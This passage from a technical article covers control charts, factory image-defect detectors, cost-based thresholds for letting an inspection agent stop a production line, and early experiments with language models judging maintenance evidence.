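W(new) = λ × reading + (1 − λ) × W(old)

In an EWMA chart with λ = 0.1, the latest reading gets 10 percent of the weight and the one ten steps earlier gets about 3.5 percent. A smaller λ averages out more noise and makes smaller shifts detectable, but a sudden large fault takes longer to move the average. EWMA and CUSUM charts suit similar problems, and both work with single readings, which is convenient when each oven has its own picture.

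All of these averages assume a long production run. When a plant makes a small batch, the run may end before the chart can signal. *Monitoring the Ratio of two Normal Variables using EWMA Type Control Charts* (Nguyen, Masereel and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a truncated average run length, which counts a run of I inspections without a signal as I + 1. It reports that in short runs an EWMA detected small and moderate shifts substantially better than a Shewhart-type chart, especially shifts of up to 5 percent. A typical design target is a truncated average equal to I. For ten inspections, a chart that meets this target and judges each inspection independently gives a false signal in about 18 percent of healthy batches, and an agent that stops the line at every signal would interrupt all of them.

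### Many channels at once

An inspection agent usually monitors more than one measurement. Suppose it reads 200 independent channels, such as pressures, temperatures and torques, and applies three-sigma limits to each. The probability that a healthy process produces at least one false signal in a round of readings is 1 − 0.9973^200, or about 42 percent. At one round a minute, a round with a false signal would occur about every two and a half minutes.

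To hold the total false-alarm probability near 0.0027, each of the 200 channels can have a probability of only about 0.0027/200 = 0.0000135, which widens its limits from 3 to about 4.35 sigma. With the wider limits, a two-sigma shift in one channel takes an average of 106 rounds to detect instead of six, and a three-sigma shift takes 11 instead of two.

Engineers can avoid much of this loss by letting only some channels lead to a stop request. With five such channels, limits of about 3.5 sigma hold their combined false-signal probability near 0.0027. The other 195 can have tighter limits and feed a list that somebody reviews once a shift. The five should be the channels whose faults ruin product fastest or escape later inspection.

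Real channels are seldom independent. Dividing the probability by 200 still keeps the total below 0.0027, but it is stricter than necessary and ignores how the channels move together. Suppose glue pressure and glue flow normally have a correlation of 0.9. If both are two sigma high, the pump is probably running a little fast. If pressure is two sigma high and flow is two sigma low, the nozzle may be blocked, even though neither reading has crossed its own limit.

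Hotelling's T² chart combines such channels into a single number that measures how unusual the readings are together, given their normal correlations. In the glue example, T² is 4.2 when both readings are high and 80 when they move in opposite directions, as they do when the nozzle is blocked. With the limit set at 11.8, which gives a false-signal probability of 0.0027, only the blocked nozzle triggers a signal.

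T² needs a good estimate of every correlation, and 200 channels have 19,900 of them. Chang and Ghafariasl therefore describe methods that first compress the channels into a few combined measures. They also note that T², like the simple Shewhart chart, is insensitive to small shifts, and that CUSUM and EWMA versions exist to correct this. After a signal, someone still has to find which channel caused it, so the agent should store the individual readings with the alarm.

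### Readings that depend on one another

Oil in a fryer can't cool by ten degrees between one reading and the next, so a hot reading usually follows another hot one. This dependence in time is called autocorrelation, and it is strong in data from fast sensors. The lag-1 autocorrelation is the correlation between each reading and the next, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

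Autocorrelation can make a control chart give false signals more often in two ways. The milder effect can shorten the average run length even when the false-signal probability at each decision is at most α. *Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proves that the average run length then can't fall below (1 + 1/α)/2, whatever the dependence. For α = 0.0027 that is 186 decisions, half the usual 370. The more serious effect is that autocorrelation can make α itself wrong. An engineer who assumes independent readings underestimates how much their average varies and sets the limits too close together. If the true standard error is one and a half times the assumed one, three-sigma limits are actually two-sigma limits, and the average run length drops from 370 to 22.

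*A digital pheromone-based approach for in-control/out-of-control classification* (Pestana and Brilhante, 2026) describes this problem at a potato-chip factory. Sensors measured the oil temperature eight times in each two-minute frying cycle, with a target of 180 °C and a nominal standard deviation of 4 °C. Each cycle formed one subgroup, and the chart plotted its mean. In theory, the chart should give one false signal every 370 subgroups, or about every 12.3 hours of frying.

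The standard chart would have stopped the fryer too often. It signalled on 2 January 2025, a day without a production halt. It also signalled under a stricter rule that required two consecutive means beyond the same limit, which according to the paper should happen by chance only about once in 229 days. In the published temperatures for 7 April, another day without a recorded interruption, three of the eleven cycles from 11:20 to 11:40 fall outside the limits of 180 ± 3 × 4/√8, or 175.8 and 184.2 °C.

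Pestana and Brilhante blame messy data and argue that averaging each cycle reduces the autocorrelation enough to justify the chart, but their own figures suggest otherwise. On 2 January, only 0.29 percent of the individual readings lay more than three standard deviations from the target, almost exactly the share expected from a normal distribution. But the raw readings had a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.634. If the correlation fades by the same factor with each further reading, the mean of eight readings has a standard deviation about 1.8 times what it would be if they were independent. The nominal three-sigma limits would then behave like 1.65-sigma limits and signal about every ten cycles, or 20 minutes. This simple model can't describe the fryer exactly, but it can produce frequent false signals without any bad data.

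Chang and Ghafariasl describe several remedies. The simplest is to keep only one reading in ten, but this makes the chart ten times slower and doesn't always work. A better method is to forecast each reading from the earlier ones and chart the forecast errors, which should be independent if the forecast is good. For subgroups like the fryer's, an engineer can also calculate the limits from the spread of the cycle means during healthy production. That spread accounts for dependence within a cycle, but not between cycles.

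Pestana and Brilhante instead used a scoring method modelled on the scent trails of ants. Each cycle gets a base score that rises with the number of readings above 184, 188 and 192 °C and falls with the number below 180 °C. The method then adjusts the score according to the next five cycles and adds points for abrupt changes and extreme readings. Finally, it adds a weighted average of the past hour's scores, so that the score fades after a lone hot cycle and builds up over a cluster of them.

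The method recognised eight of the ten out-of-control cases and three of the four normal ones, a sensitivity of 80 percent and a specificity of 75 percent. Eight of its nine alarms were correct. With only ten out-of-control cases, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 44 to 97 percent. The table of results is headed March–April, but the study's list of alarms has only five entries for those months, so it is unclear how many of the cases were independent of the data used to design the scores.

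The specificity is even harder to use because it is based on only four normal cases. The fryer ran about 600 cycles a day for four months, or roughly 60,000 cycles, nearly all of them presumably normal. The factory can't estimate how many false stops to expect in a week from four cases, so the study doesn't show that the new scores beat a standard chart with properly calculated limits.

The score also depends on the next five cycles, so it is only available ten minutes later. The alarm on 29 March is listed at 13:46, when no reading had exceeded 181.3 °C. The oil reached 194.9 °C at 13:50, so the listed time probably marks the start of the episode, not the moment a live system could have detected it. Low temperatures reduce the base score, which makes the method poorly suited to finding oil that is too cold, even though many cold cycles reportedly produced undercooked chips.

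The paper describes the work as exploratory and reports no reliable rule for forecasting a halt. Supervisors did find the alarms and the colour-coded temperature display useful. This reasonably supports using such scores to alert a person, but not to stop the fryer.

### Turning image scores into a process signal

To get from scores for single parts to a signal about the process, Kang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Vision in Smart Manufacturing*, feed the scores into a modified EWMA called MODERN-Chart. A neural network first estimates the probability p that a picture shows a defect. The chart then updates its accumulated evidence E:

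E(new) = max[0, λ(p − μ) + (1 − λ)E(old)]

Here μ is the average score of pictures from the normal process, and λ is 0.1. Suppose correct ovens score 0.02 on average and an oven with a wrong gasket scores 0.97. One wrong gasket raises E from zero to 0.095, and after ten more ovens with the average score of 0.02, E falls to 0.033. Three wrong gaskets in a row raise E from zero to 0.26. With a limit of 0.2, a single wrong gasket would therefore not signal an excursion, but a box of wrong gaskets would signal one at the third oven.

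The maximum in the formula keeps E from falling below zero. Without it, a long run of unusually low scores would push E well below zero, and the chart would then take longer to signal a new fault.

No simple formula gives the right control limit, so Kang and colleagues find it by bootstrap, a method that reuses existing data to simulate new runs:

1. The computer draws a good picture at random from the stored set and may rotate or flip it to add variety.
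2. It updates E with that picture's score and keeps drawing until E crosses a trial limit.
3. It repeats this many times and averages the run lengths.
4. It raises or lowers the limit until the average matches the target, for example 1,000 pictures.

A few hundred pictures of good parts are enough to set the limit, whereas training a deep network typically takes tens of thousands of pictures. A plant can therefore take a network trained elsewhere, test whether it separates the plant's own good and bad parts, and recalculate only the limit.

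The main test used DAGM, a public set of artificially generated surface textures in ten classes. In each run, the first 20 pictures were good and the rest were defective. The target average run length was 1,000, which implies an early signal in about 2 percent of runs. Over 100 runs per class, the chart signalled exactly at picture 21 in 94 to 100 percent of runs and too early in 0 to 6 percent, so the false-signal rate was close to its design value.

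Kang and colleagues also compared their chart, MODERN-Chart, with an older method on simulated textures that suited the older method. MODERN-Chart signalled at the first defective picture in every run they counted, while the older method took about 130 pictures longer on average. The tests on real products were small. The test on electric commutators, which are motor parts, used 14 good pictures and one defective one, and MODERN-Chart signalled at the defective one. For leather with cuts, it signalled at the second defective picture. The older method gave false signals in both tests.

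Detection was easier in these tests than it would be in many factories, because every part was bad after the change. A worn tool may spoil only one part in twenty. The limit was also very low. In the DAGM test it corresponded to accumulated evidence of at most 0.0275, so a single picture that scored about 0.3 above normal could trigger the chart, which is why it reacted to the first bad picture.

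On the oven line, such a limit would cause a false stop every time a worker made a single mistake. If workers normally fit one wrong gasket per 500 ovens, the chart would signal at least that often, even though the bootstrap limit was calculated to give 1,000 ovens between false signals. Including the normal share of defective parts in the bootstrap sample raises the limit enough that isolated defects no longer trigger it. Drawing pictures at random also loses their order in time, so the simulated runs don't reflect slow changes such as dust collecting on the lens. An engineer should therefore replay several weeks of pictures in their original order before relying on the calculated limit. Kang and colleagues plan controlled experiments with industry partners, which would provide much stronger evidence than the tests so far.

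### How well image detectors do on factory data

A chart can only be as good as the scores plotted on it. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (Baitieva, Bouaouni and colleagues, 2025), written by staff at the car-parts supplier Valeo and the chip maker Intel, tested eight image detectors on eight datasets, several of them with defects from real production. The detectors learn from pictures of good parts and give a high score to anything that looks different.

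Researchers usually rate such detectors by AUROC, the probability that a random bad part gets a higher score than a random good one. Guessing gives 50 percent, and the best detectors exceed 99.9 percent on MVTec AD, a popular dataset with lab-made defects. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, while a factory must choose one. Baitieva and colleagues therefore also set the threshold so that the detector misses 2 percent of the bad parts, and count how many good parts it passes. The table shows the results for PatchCore, a widely used detector that compares each picture with stored features of good parts.

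| Dataset | AUROC | Good parts passed | Good parts wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| BTAD (industrial products) | 95.5% | 67.3% | 32.7% |
| MPDD (metal parts) | 94.9% | 66.1% | 33.9% |
| SensumSODF (pills) | 93.2% | 45.0% | 55.0% |
| VIADUCT, 12 categories | 86.5% | 49.6% | 50.4% |
| VAD (one product, over 20 defect types) | 88.0% | 16.5% | 83.5% |

On VAD, PatchCore has an AUROC of 88 percent but rejects five good parts in six. On a line that builds 480 good ovens a shift, about 400 would fail the inspection. AUROC can also rank detectors in the wrong order for a factory. MSFlow's AUROC on VAD is lower, at 84.4 percent, yet it passes more of the good parts, 26.6 percent. No detector in the test passed more than three good parts in ten on VAD. Training on bad parts as well hardly helped. With 1,000 pictures of defective parts from VAD, the better of two such methods passed 21.3 percent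 of the good parts.

The 2 percent miss rate is a choice. A maker of brake parts may want a lower one, while an oven maker with a second inspection later in the line can accept a higher one and reject far fewer good parts. A buyer should decide what miss rate the plant can accept and ask the vendor for the false-reject rate at that setting, measured on the plant's own parts. The buyer should also ask how many bad parts were used to measure the miss rate, because 2 percent of 50 bad parts is a single missed part.

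Conditions in the plant also change. When Baitieva and colleagues added noise, blur, shadows and shifts in perspective and colour to pictures from three datasets, PatchCore's average AUROC fell from 91.6 to 74.4 percent. Another detector, RD4AD, fell from 90.7 to 48.6 percent, which is no better than guessing. Real changes in lighting, background and camera angle on pictures of engine blades caused smaller losses, of about 2 to 17 points. A general rise in scores may therefore mean that the camera has moved while the process is fine. These tests did not include deliberate changes to the pictures, which an attacker can aim at a particular detector's weaknesses.

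A sharper camera may not help. PatchCore improved with resolution, passing an average of 33, 41 and 60 percent of the good parts at 128, 256 and 512 pixels a side. RD4AD was best at 256 pixels and got worse at 512. Kang and colleagues argue that higher resolution can hurt because the network has more patterns to search through. In a small simulation, their own network found a defect every time at 128 pixels but did no better than chance at 512. But they trained it on only 100 pictures, so a plant should test the resolutions on its own parts before it buys new equipment.

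Baitieva and colleagues included no detectors newer than 2024 and no vision-language models, so some current systems may do better. Their results are still a good reason to distrust a high score on a laboratory benchmark.

A detector that is too unreliable to stop the line over one part can still be good at detecting an excursion across a batch. Suppose an engineer chooses a threshold at which the camera flags 10 percent of good ovens and 60 percent of bad ones. In a batch of 50 good ovens, it flags five on average, and the probability of 12 or more flags is only about 0.3 percent. If an excursion makes 30 percent of the ovens bad, the average rises to 12.5, and each batch has a 62 percent chance of reaching 12. An agent that uses 12 flags as its criterion would usually detect the excursion within two batches. These probabilities assume that the flags are independent. They would not be if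 the lens were smeared, and the camera could then flag 12 ovens without an excursion.

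## Deciding whether a detection justifies a stop

Twelve flagged ovens in a batch of 50 would be rare on a healthy line. But to decide whether to stop, an agent also needs to know how often excursions happen on this line and how much harm a needless stop or a missed excursion would do.

### The stop threshold

Let p be the probability that the excursion is real, given everything the agent has observed. Let C be the cost of a false stop, including lost output and the work of restarting. Let L be the extra loss if a real excursion continues instead of ending now.

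| | The excursion is real | There is no excursion |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | 0 | C |
| Run on | L | 0 |

The top left cell is zero because of an assumption: a real excursion needs a stop sooner or later. The plant then pays for that stop whichever choice the agent makes, so its cost drops out of the comparison. Stopping now has an expected cost of (1 − p)C, and running on has an expected cost of pL. Stopping is cheaper when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, which rearranges to

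p > C/(C + L)

The right-hand side is the stop threshold. If a missed excursion costs as much as a false stop, the threshold is 0.5. If it costs nine times as much, the threshold is 0.1, and the agent should stop even though nine in ten detections at that level are false.

The assumption fails when someone can fix the fault while the line runs, for example by turning up the pressure at a glue nozzle. A stop then costs C even if the excursion is real, and the condition for stopping becomes p > C/L. If L is smaller than C, no detection justifies a stop, even if the excursion is certain to be real.

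The rule is a special case of Elkan's principle in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001) that a classifier should choose the prediction with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits Elkan with the same threshold, which is the cost of a false positive divided by the sum of the costs of a false positive and a false negative.

### How often a signal is real

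In this example, a line makes ten dishwasher pumps a minute. A halt costs $400 a minute, within the range of $300 to $500 that GE Appliances gave NPR for one assembly line. All the other figures are invented. The agent makes a decision every two minutes. An excursion begins on average once every 50 hours of running, and the detector has a 90 percent chance of detecting it at each decision. On a healthy line, the chance of a false signal at each decision is 0.0027, the usual rate for three-sigma limits.

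The agent makes 1,500 decisions in 50 hours. About four of them produce a false signal (1,500 × 0.0027 = 4.05), while the one excursion has a 0.9 probability of producing a true signal at the first attempt. The probability that a given signal is real is therefore 0.9/(0.9 + 4.05), or 0.18. About four out of five alarms are false, even though the agent is right about healthy product 99.7 percent of the time, because nearly all the product it inspects is healthy.

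How often excursions occur, the base rate, matters as much as the detector's quality. With the same detector, p would be 0.53 if excursions came every 10 hours and 0.02 if they came every 500 hours. CISA and ASD's ACSC ask operators to compare the false positives they expect from an AI system with the base rate of true positives.

The base rate also falls as a plant gets better. In *True And False Alarms in Quality Control*, Baudin (2024) gives the example of a line that makes 1,000 units a day and measures every one. At first it has 100 true alarms a day and 2.7 false ones. He assumes that true alarms fall by 30 percent each time cumulative output doubles, which leaves about five a day after a year. The detector hasn't changed, so there are still 2.7 false alarms a day, and the share of alarms that are real drops from 97 percent to 65 percent. Letting an agent stop the line can therefore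 be justified when the line is troubled but no longer justified once it improves.

Baudin suggests using the share of product that later stations or customers report as defective as a lower bound on the base rate. This works poorly for an agent that looks for excursions, because isolated slips also cause defects and one long excursion can cause hundreds. It is better to count the separate excursions in the repair records and divide the running hours by that count, which gives the average running time between excursions.

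### What one signal justifies

Suppose a false stop on the pump line lasts 20 minutes and each minute costs $400, so C, the cost of a false stop, is $8,000. During an excursion, 40 percent of the pumps are bad. If the agent dismisses a signal, it ignores any repeats until a person checks the line an hour later. By then, a real excursion has produced 240 bad pumps.

The cost of a bad pump depends on where the fault is found. If a test at the end of the line catches every bad pump, each one costs $60 to scrap. L is then $14,400 and the threshold is 8,000/22,400, or 0.36, so a single signal, with p at 0.18, doesn't justify a stop. If the fault shows up only in the customer's kitchen, a repair visit and a ruined floor might cost $2,000 a pump. L is then $480,000 and the threshold falls to 0.016. The same signal now justifies a stop, because p is more than ten times the threshold.

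The same figures give the excursion rate above which one signal justifies a stop. For the $60 pump, that rate is one excursion every 20 hours. For the $2,000 pump, it is one every 670 hours or so.

### When to check first

The agent can often check a detection with a second measurement or judgement before acting on it. Suppose this check takes two minutes, confirms 95 percent of real excursions and wrongly confirms 5 percent of false detections. The agent stops the line if the check confirms the detection and otherwise lets it run.

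| Choice after one signal | Expected cost if a bad pump costs $60 | Expected cost if a bad pump costs $2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Stop now | $6,540 | $6,540 |
| Check first | $540 | $7,460 |
| Run on for an hour | $2,620 | $87,300 |

For the cheaper pump, the $540 consists of about $330 for false stops that the check fails to prevent, $130 for excursions it misses and $80 for bad pumps made while the agent waits. For the costlier pump, the false stops still cost $330, but the missed excursions cost about $4,370 and the two-minute wait about $2,770, so the agent should stop that line without waiting for the check. The margin is narrow, and a check that took less than about 80 seconds would be worth waiting for.

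Doctors face the same choice when they can treat a patient, send the patient home or order a test. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer split the single treatment threshold in two. The doctor does nothing below the testing threshold, treats without a test above the test-treatment threshold, and orders a test in between. On the pump line, the check is the best choice when p is between 0.03 and 0.87 if a bad pump costs $60, and between 0.0009 and 0.16 if it costs $2,000. A p of 0.18 is just above the upper limit for the $2,000 case, so stopping without a check is the best choice there.

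*Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* says that a test is useful only if its result is likely to change what the doctor does. Likewise, a check wastes time if the inspection agent would stop the line after either result.

### When a check is independent

The 5 percent rate of wrong confirmations holds only if the check and the detector make unrelated mistakes. A confirmation then raises p from 0.18 to 0.81. But if both use the same camera, a smear on the lens that causes a false alarm will also appear in the second picture. If the check repeats 80 percent of the detector's false alarms, a confirmation raises p only to 0.21, still below the threshold of 0.36 for the $60 pump. Stopping the line on such a confirmation would have an expected cost of about $5,450, twice that of letting it run.

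A vendor's accuracy figure for the check can't reveal this problem, because the 95 and 5 percent might be correct for pictures drawn at random but wrong for pictures the detector has already flagged by mistake. The plant has to test the check on the detector's own false alarms. If it has 50 on file and the check wrongly confirms 30, the false-confirmation rate to use in the calculation is 60 percent.

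A different physical measurement is more likely to be independent than a second model that looks at the same picture. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to validate AI output with alternative sensors, such as vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and the human senses. On the pump line, the check could be a pressure test or a person with a gauge. Even those can share a cause of error with the camera. A good pump sitting crooked in its fixture may look wrong and also fail the pressure test.

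### Adding a product hold

So far the agent could only stop, check or run on, and in the $2,000 case every bad pump went to the customer. A product hold lowers L, because if the plant sets the pumps aside and re-tests them before shipping, a bad pump costs $60 in scrap instead of $2,000. Suppose re-testing costs $3 a pump and finds every bad one. The pumps made before the signal need re-testing whatever the agent does, so the cost of re-testing them doesn't affect its decision.

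| Choice for the $2,000 pump | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Stop now | $6,540 |
| Hold, and run on for an hour | $4,420 |
| Hold and check, then stop if the check confirms | $1,970 |

The last line assumes that the hold lasts the full hour even if the check finds nothing, so an excursion the check missed still can't reach a customer. The hold gives the agent time to check first; without it, the agent should have stopped the line at once. Keeping the line running under a hold also raises the stop threshold. If H is the cost of re-testing the held pumps, which the plant pays whether or not the excursion is real, the threshold becomes (C − H)/(C + L). With H at $1,800 and L back at $14,400, that is 0.28 instead of 0.016.

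The result depends on how many bad pumps the re-test misses. If it misses one in twenty, holding the pumps and running on for an hour costs about $8,650, more than stopping. The cost of holding and checking rises only to about $2,320, and this remains the best choice because the line rarely runs for long with a real fault. Running for an hour also requires room to hold 600 pumps. If the plant has room for only 200, the line can run for only 20 minutes.

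### Choosing the detector's limits by cost

The calculation so far takes the detector's signals as given and determines how to respond to each one. Engineers can also consider costs earlier, when they set the control chart's limits. In *Economic Design of Memory-Type Control Charts*, Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi (2017) trace this approach to Duncan, who studied it in 1956 for Shewhart-type charts. In an economic design, the engineer adds up the costs of one full cycle, from a healthy process through an excursion to its repair, and divides by the cycle's expected length. The costs include production in both states, false alarms, finding and repairing the cause, and sampling. The engineer then looks for the chart settings with the lowest average cost per hour.

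A simplified calculation for the pump line shows how much the limits affect cost. Suppose the agent stops at every signal and takes a new reading every two minutes, and the readings are independent and normally distributed. At three sigma, false stops cost about $32,400 per excursion. Limits of 3.5 sigma reduce that to $5,600. They also slow detection, but the delay adds only about $80 per excursion for the $60 pump and $2,700 for the $2,000 pump, so the wider limits save money on both. Widening the limits to four sigma saves another $4,800 in false stops but adds $170 in delay costs for the $60 pump and $5,800 for the $2,000 pump, so it saves money only on the $60 pump.

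Full economic models also cover what happens after a signal. *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024) has separate terms for the time a false alarm takes, the cost of searching for a cause that doesn't exist, and whether production continues during the search. For an inspection agent, this last yes-or-no term is the choice between an alert and a stop.

These models are easy to get wrong. Ahmadi-Javid and Ebadi found that many papers had applied Lorenzen and Vance's 1986 cost formula to charts with a memory, such as the EWMA and CUSUM, where it doesn't hold. Such a chart has already accumulated some evidence when an excursion begins, so its average run length from a fresh start doesn't correctly measure the delay. In their tests on EWMA charts, the formula was off by up to 20 percent. They recommend simulating the costs instead, and found 10,000 simulated cycles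 accurate enough.

*An economic comparison of inspection and control charting using simulation* (1997) reported that none of the analytical methods for economic design had found wide use in practice. One likely reason is that a plant must know many costs and rates before it can start using them. An inspection agent needs many of the same figures, but it also produces records that a plant can use to estimate them.

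### Deciding again at every reading

Assuming that a dismissed signal stays dismissed for an hour overstates the risk of keeping the line running, because an agent that keeps taking readings can still stop the line two minutes later. The theory of quickest detection covers this situation, in which the agent decides again after each new reading.

*A Bayes Approach to a Quality Control Model* (Girshick and Rubin, 1952) derived optimal procedures for a production process that moves between working and repair states with known probabilities. The best rule updates p, the probability that the process has gone wrong, after each item and sends the process for repair when p passes a critical value. In the 1960s Albert Shiryaev proved a similar result for detecting a change as early as possible. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) gives the theorem that, for a given probability of a false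 alarm, a threshold on p gives the shortest average delay. According to *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026), the exact proof applies when the chance that a change begins is the same at every reading.

The update has two steps. Before each reading, the agent raises p slightly to allow for an excursion that has just begun:

p(before) = p(old) + (1 − p(old)) × ρ

Here ρ is the chance that an excursion begins between two readings, 1/1,500 on the pump line. The agent then multiplies the odds, p/(1 − p), by how much more likely the new reading is in an excursion than on a healthy line. A signal multiplies them by 0.9/0.0027, or 333, and a quiet reading by about 0.1. After one signal p is about 0.2. If the next reading is also a signal, p rises to 0.99, but if it is quiet, p falls to 0.02.

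If the detector's errors are independent, its next reading is an excellent confirming check. Even for the $2,000 pump, waiting for a second signal has an expected cost of about $3,250, half the cost of stopping at once. But if 80 percent of false signals recur at the next reading, as they might with a smeared lens, waiting costs about $8,470 and the agent should stop the line immediately. The potato-chip fryer's chart signalled twice in a row on a day without a halt, which is a reason for caution about assuming that errors are independent.

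Taylor (1965), in *Statistical Control of a Bernoulli Process*, calculated the critical value for a simple case of Girshick and Rubin's model. The process has a 2 percent chance of going bad before each item. One percent of items are defective while the process is good and 20 percent once it is bad, and a defective item costs 0.6 times as much as a repair. The cheapest rule is to repair the process when p exceeds 0.70. Even under this rule, about a quarter of repairs are made while the process is still good, so a false stop doesn't prove that the rule was wrong.

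An operator can apply Taylor's rule without a computer. The operator ignores the first item after a repair. If the next 14 items are all good, the first defective item after them triggers a repair. If one of the 14 is defective, the second defective item triggers the repair. An engineer could program this into a PLC as two counters. The critical value doesn't have to be exact, since setting it at 0.60 or 0.80 raises the average cost by only about 0.6 percent.

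Halme and Koivunen describe two cases in which the cost of a delay may not be a fixed amount per minute. In the first, damage accelerates, as when a cracked die breaks up and wrecks the press. If losses grow by a constant factor with each reading, a CUSUM chart that adds a small constant at every step is optimal in the worst case and signals earlier than the ordinary chart. The second case is a worn tool. If the plant replaces it shortly before it would have failed, the "false" stop wastes only the end of the tool's life, so the cost of the stop should depend on how early it came.

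The formula also leaves out how repeated false stops affect the people who answer them. A rule to stop whenever p exceeds 0.016 allows up to 98 percent of the agent's stops to be false. That is justified on paper when a missed excursion is expensive enough, but the people answering the calls may not accept it. Baudin warns that too low a ratio of true to false alarms destroys the alarms' credibility. If operators start clearing stops without looking, stopping no longer prevents the loss L, which was the reason for the low threshold. In such a plant, a hold and a better check are more useful than a lower threshold.

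### When the base rate is uncertain

A plant rarely knows its base rate well. Suppose the figure of one excursion per 50 hours comes from four excursions in 200 hours. With so few cases, the true interval could plausibly be from about 20 to 180 hours, which would put p after one signal from 0.36 down to 0.06. For the $60 pump, checking first is the best choice across that range. For the $2,000 pump without a hold, the best choice changes from stopping to checking once the interval exceeds about 57 hours.

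An engineer should run the calculation at both ends of the plausible range for the base rate. If both results support the same decision, the engineer doesn't need a better estimate. If they don't, adding a hold or a faster check is usually cheaper than collecting excursions for a year. A new line has no history, so the average run length is a more practical starting point. Halme and Koivunen point out that its guarantee holds regardless of when a change occurs, whereas the probability of a false alarm depends on an assumed base rate that may not be available.

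The base rate also changes from hour to hour. An excursion is more likely just after a tool change, a restart or the delivery of a new lot of parts. An agent that uses a separate rate for the first hour after each of these events will make better decisions than one that uses the yearly average.

### When a score is not a probability

The rule needs a probability, but a model's score may not be one, even if it looks like one. A model is calibrated if its scores match how often the detections are real, so that about 20 percent of the cases it scores at 0.2 are real. *To do or not to do* (2021) warns that the cost-based threshold works only with calibrated probabilities, not with scores that merely rank cases by how suspicious they are. A model can rank every bad oven above every good one and still give all of them scores that are far too high.

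For example, suppose the oven camera's developers trained it on equal numbers of correct and wrong gaskets, and a score of 0.97 meant a 97 percent chance of a wrong gasket on those pictures. In the factory, only one oven in 500 has the wrong gasket, so the agent has to divide the odds of 0.97 to 0.03 by 499. The probability that this oven has the wrong gasket is then only about 6 percent. Even this corrected figure applies to a single oven, so the agent still has to work out how likely an excursion is.

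When a model's scores are badly calibrated, engineers can convert them into calibrated probabilities and then apply the theoretical cost-based threshold, as *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (2022) notes. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* describes another option, in which engineers skip the theoretical threshold, try many thresholds on recorded data and keep the one whose errors would have cost the least.

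Both methods need examples of real excursions, and low thresholds require the most. At a threshold of 0.016, an engineer has to distinguish signals that are real 1 percent of the time from those that are real 3 percent of the time. A hundred past signals would contain, on average, one real excursion in the first case and three in the second, a difference that chance can easily produce. With so few records, the agent should treat the signal as a reason for a hold and a check.

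### Harm to people

An analyst can enter any cost into the formula, including an injury, which makes it dangerous to use where people can get hurt. Suppose one bad pump in 200,000 kills someone, and the analyst prices a life at $10 million. The expected harm from the 240 bad pumps made in an hour's excursion is then $12,000. Adding this to the $14,400 in scrap lowers the stop threshold only from 0.36 to 0.23. With p at 0.18, the agent would let the line run and the pumps ship, risking a death to avoid losing twenty minutes of production.

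If a fault can injure a customer, the plant should require, before calculating anything, that no suspect product ships until somebody has cleared it with a test that can find the fault. The agent can then use the threshold to decide how long the line runs under that hold, since only scrap and lost time remain at stake. Hazards to workers don't belong in the calculation because they are handled by the safety functions, and CISA and ASD's ACSC leave responsibility for those functions with humans.

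The same caution applies to C when a restart can injure someone, because no hourly rate for lost output includes that risk. In those cases, engineers should use the threshold only for stops already permitted under the hazard analysis.

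## Using a language model to judge the evidence

After a single signal on the pump line, the probability of a real excursion was only 0.18. The plant's records often contain facts that would raise or lower that probability, for example in a technician's note, a delivery slip or a neighbouring station's results, but the detector doesn't read them. A language model can look them up after the detection and before the line is stopped. It can also get them wrong, so the designer has to choose how much of the decision to leave to it.

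### What the model can add

Suppose the camera flags a pump at 10:40, and the model finds a note in the maintenance log that a technician tightened the camera's bracket at 10:30. If the plant's records show that such work is ten times as common before false signals as before real ones, the odds of a real excursion fall tenfold, and the probability drops from 0.18 to 0.02. For the $60 pump, that is too low to justify even a confirming check. If the model instead finds that the station started a new lot of seals at 10:30, and such a change is five times as common before real excursions as before false signals, the probability rises to 0.53. That is above the stop threshold of 0.36, so the plant should stop the line if it has no quick check.

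The model can also compare stations. If two stations fit seals from the same lot and only one produces flagged pumps, the lot is probably not the cause. *Industrial Agentic AI* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists operating data, alarms, maintenance records, technical documents and past faults as material that a maintenance agent can combine in this way. A good guess at the cause also shortens the stop, because the team leader knows where to look first. At $400 a minute, cutting five minutes of searching saves $2,000.

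The best argument for a language model is that nobody can write a rule for every situation. Twenty conditions, each present or absent, can combine in more than a million ways. Technicians also write their notes in free text, and a keyword search for "bracket" will miss "cam 4 mount loose again". *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), a University of Stuttgart dissertation, argues that language models suit the many rare cases where fixed logic becomes unmanageable.

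### When a fixed rule is better

If a plant already knows that work on the camera causes false signals, it doesn't need a language model to guard against them. The technician can press a button on the operator screen after touching the camera, and a rule can then require a confirming check for the next hour. The rule responds in milliseconds and gives the same result every time.

Xia concedes that conventional PLC control remains more efficient and reliable for simple, repetitive tasks with few scenarios. Most stop decisions on an established line are like this. A sensible division is to let fixed rules handle familiar alarms and call the model only for those the rules don't explain. When the model finds the same cause a third time, an engineer should turn it into a rule.

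### Four experiments

*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) tested language models on two tasks. In the first, the model was given a map of a plant's states and the permitted moves between them, and had to find a route from a fault state back to normal operation. Software checked each proposed route and sent back any errors, and the model could try again up to five times. The test used 20 maps at each of ten sizes. GPT-4o found a valid route at the first attempt on 80 to 100 percent of the maps, depending on the size, and on all of them after retries. A small Llama model found one on only 25 percent of the largest maps at first and 30 percent after retries.

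The perfect score after retries depends on route-checking software that can determine with certainty whether a move is permitted. No equivalent check exists for whether an excursion is under way, or the plant would use it instead of the agent. Retries can therefore fix a badly formed stop request, but they can't be expected to correct a wrong judgement about the process.

The second task was to hold the average temperature of two small heaters steady while a fan cooled one of them. On the real heaters, the average error with GPT-3.5 was about a third larger than with a conventional controller. In a simulation of the same setup, it was three times as large.

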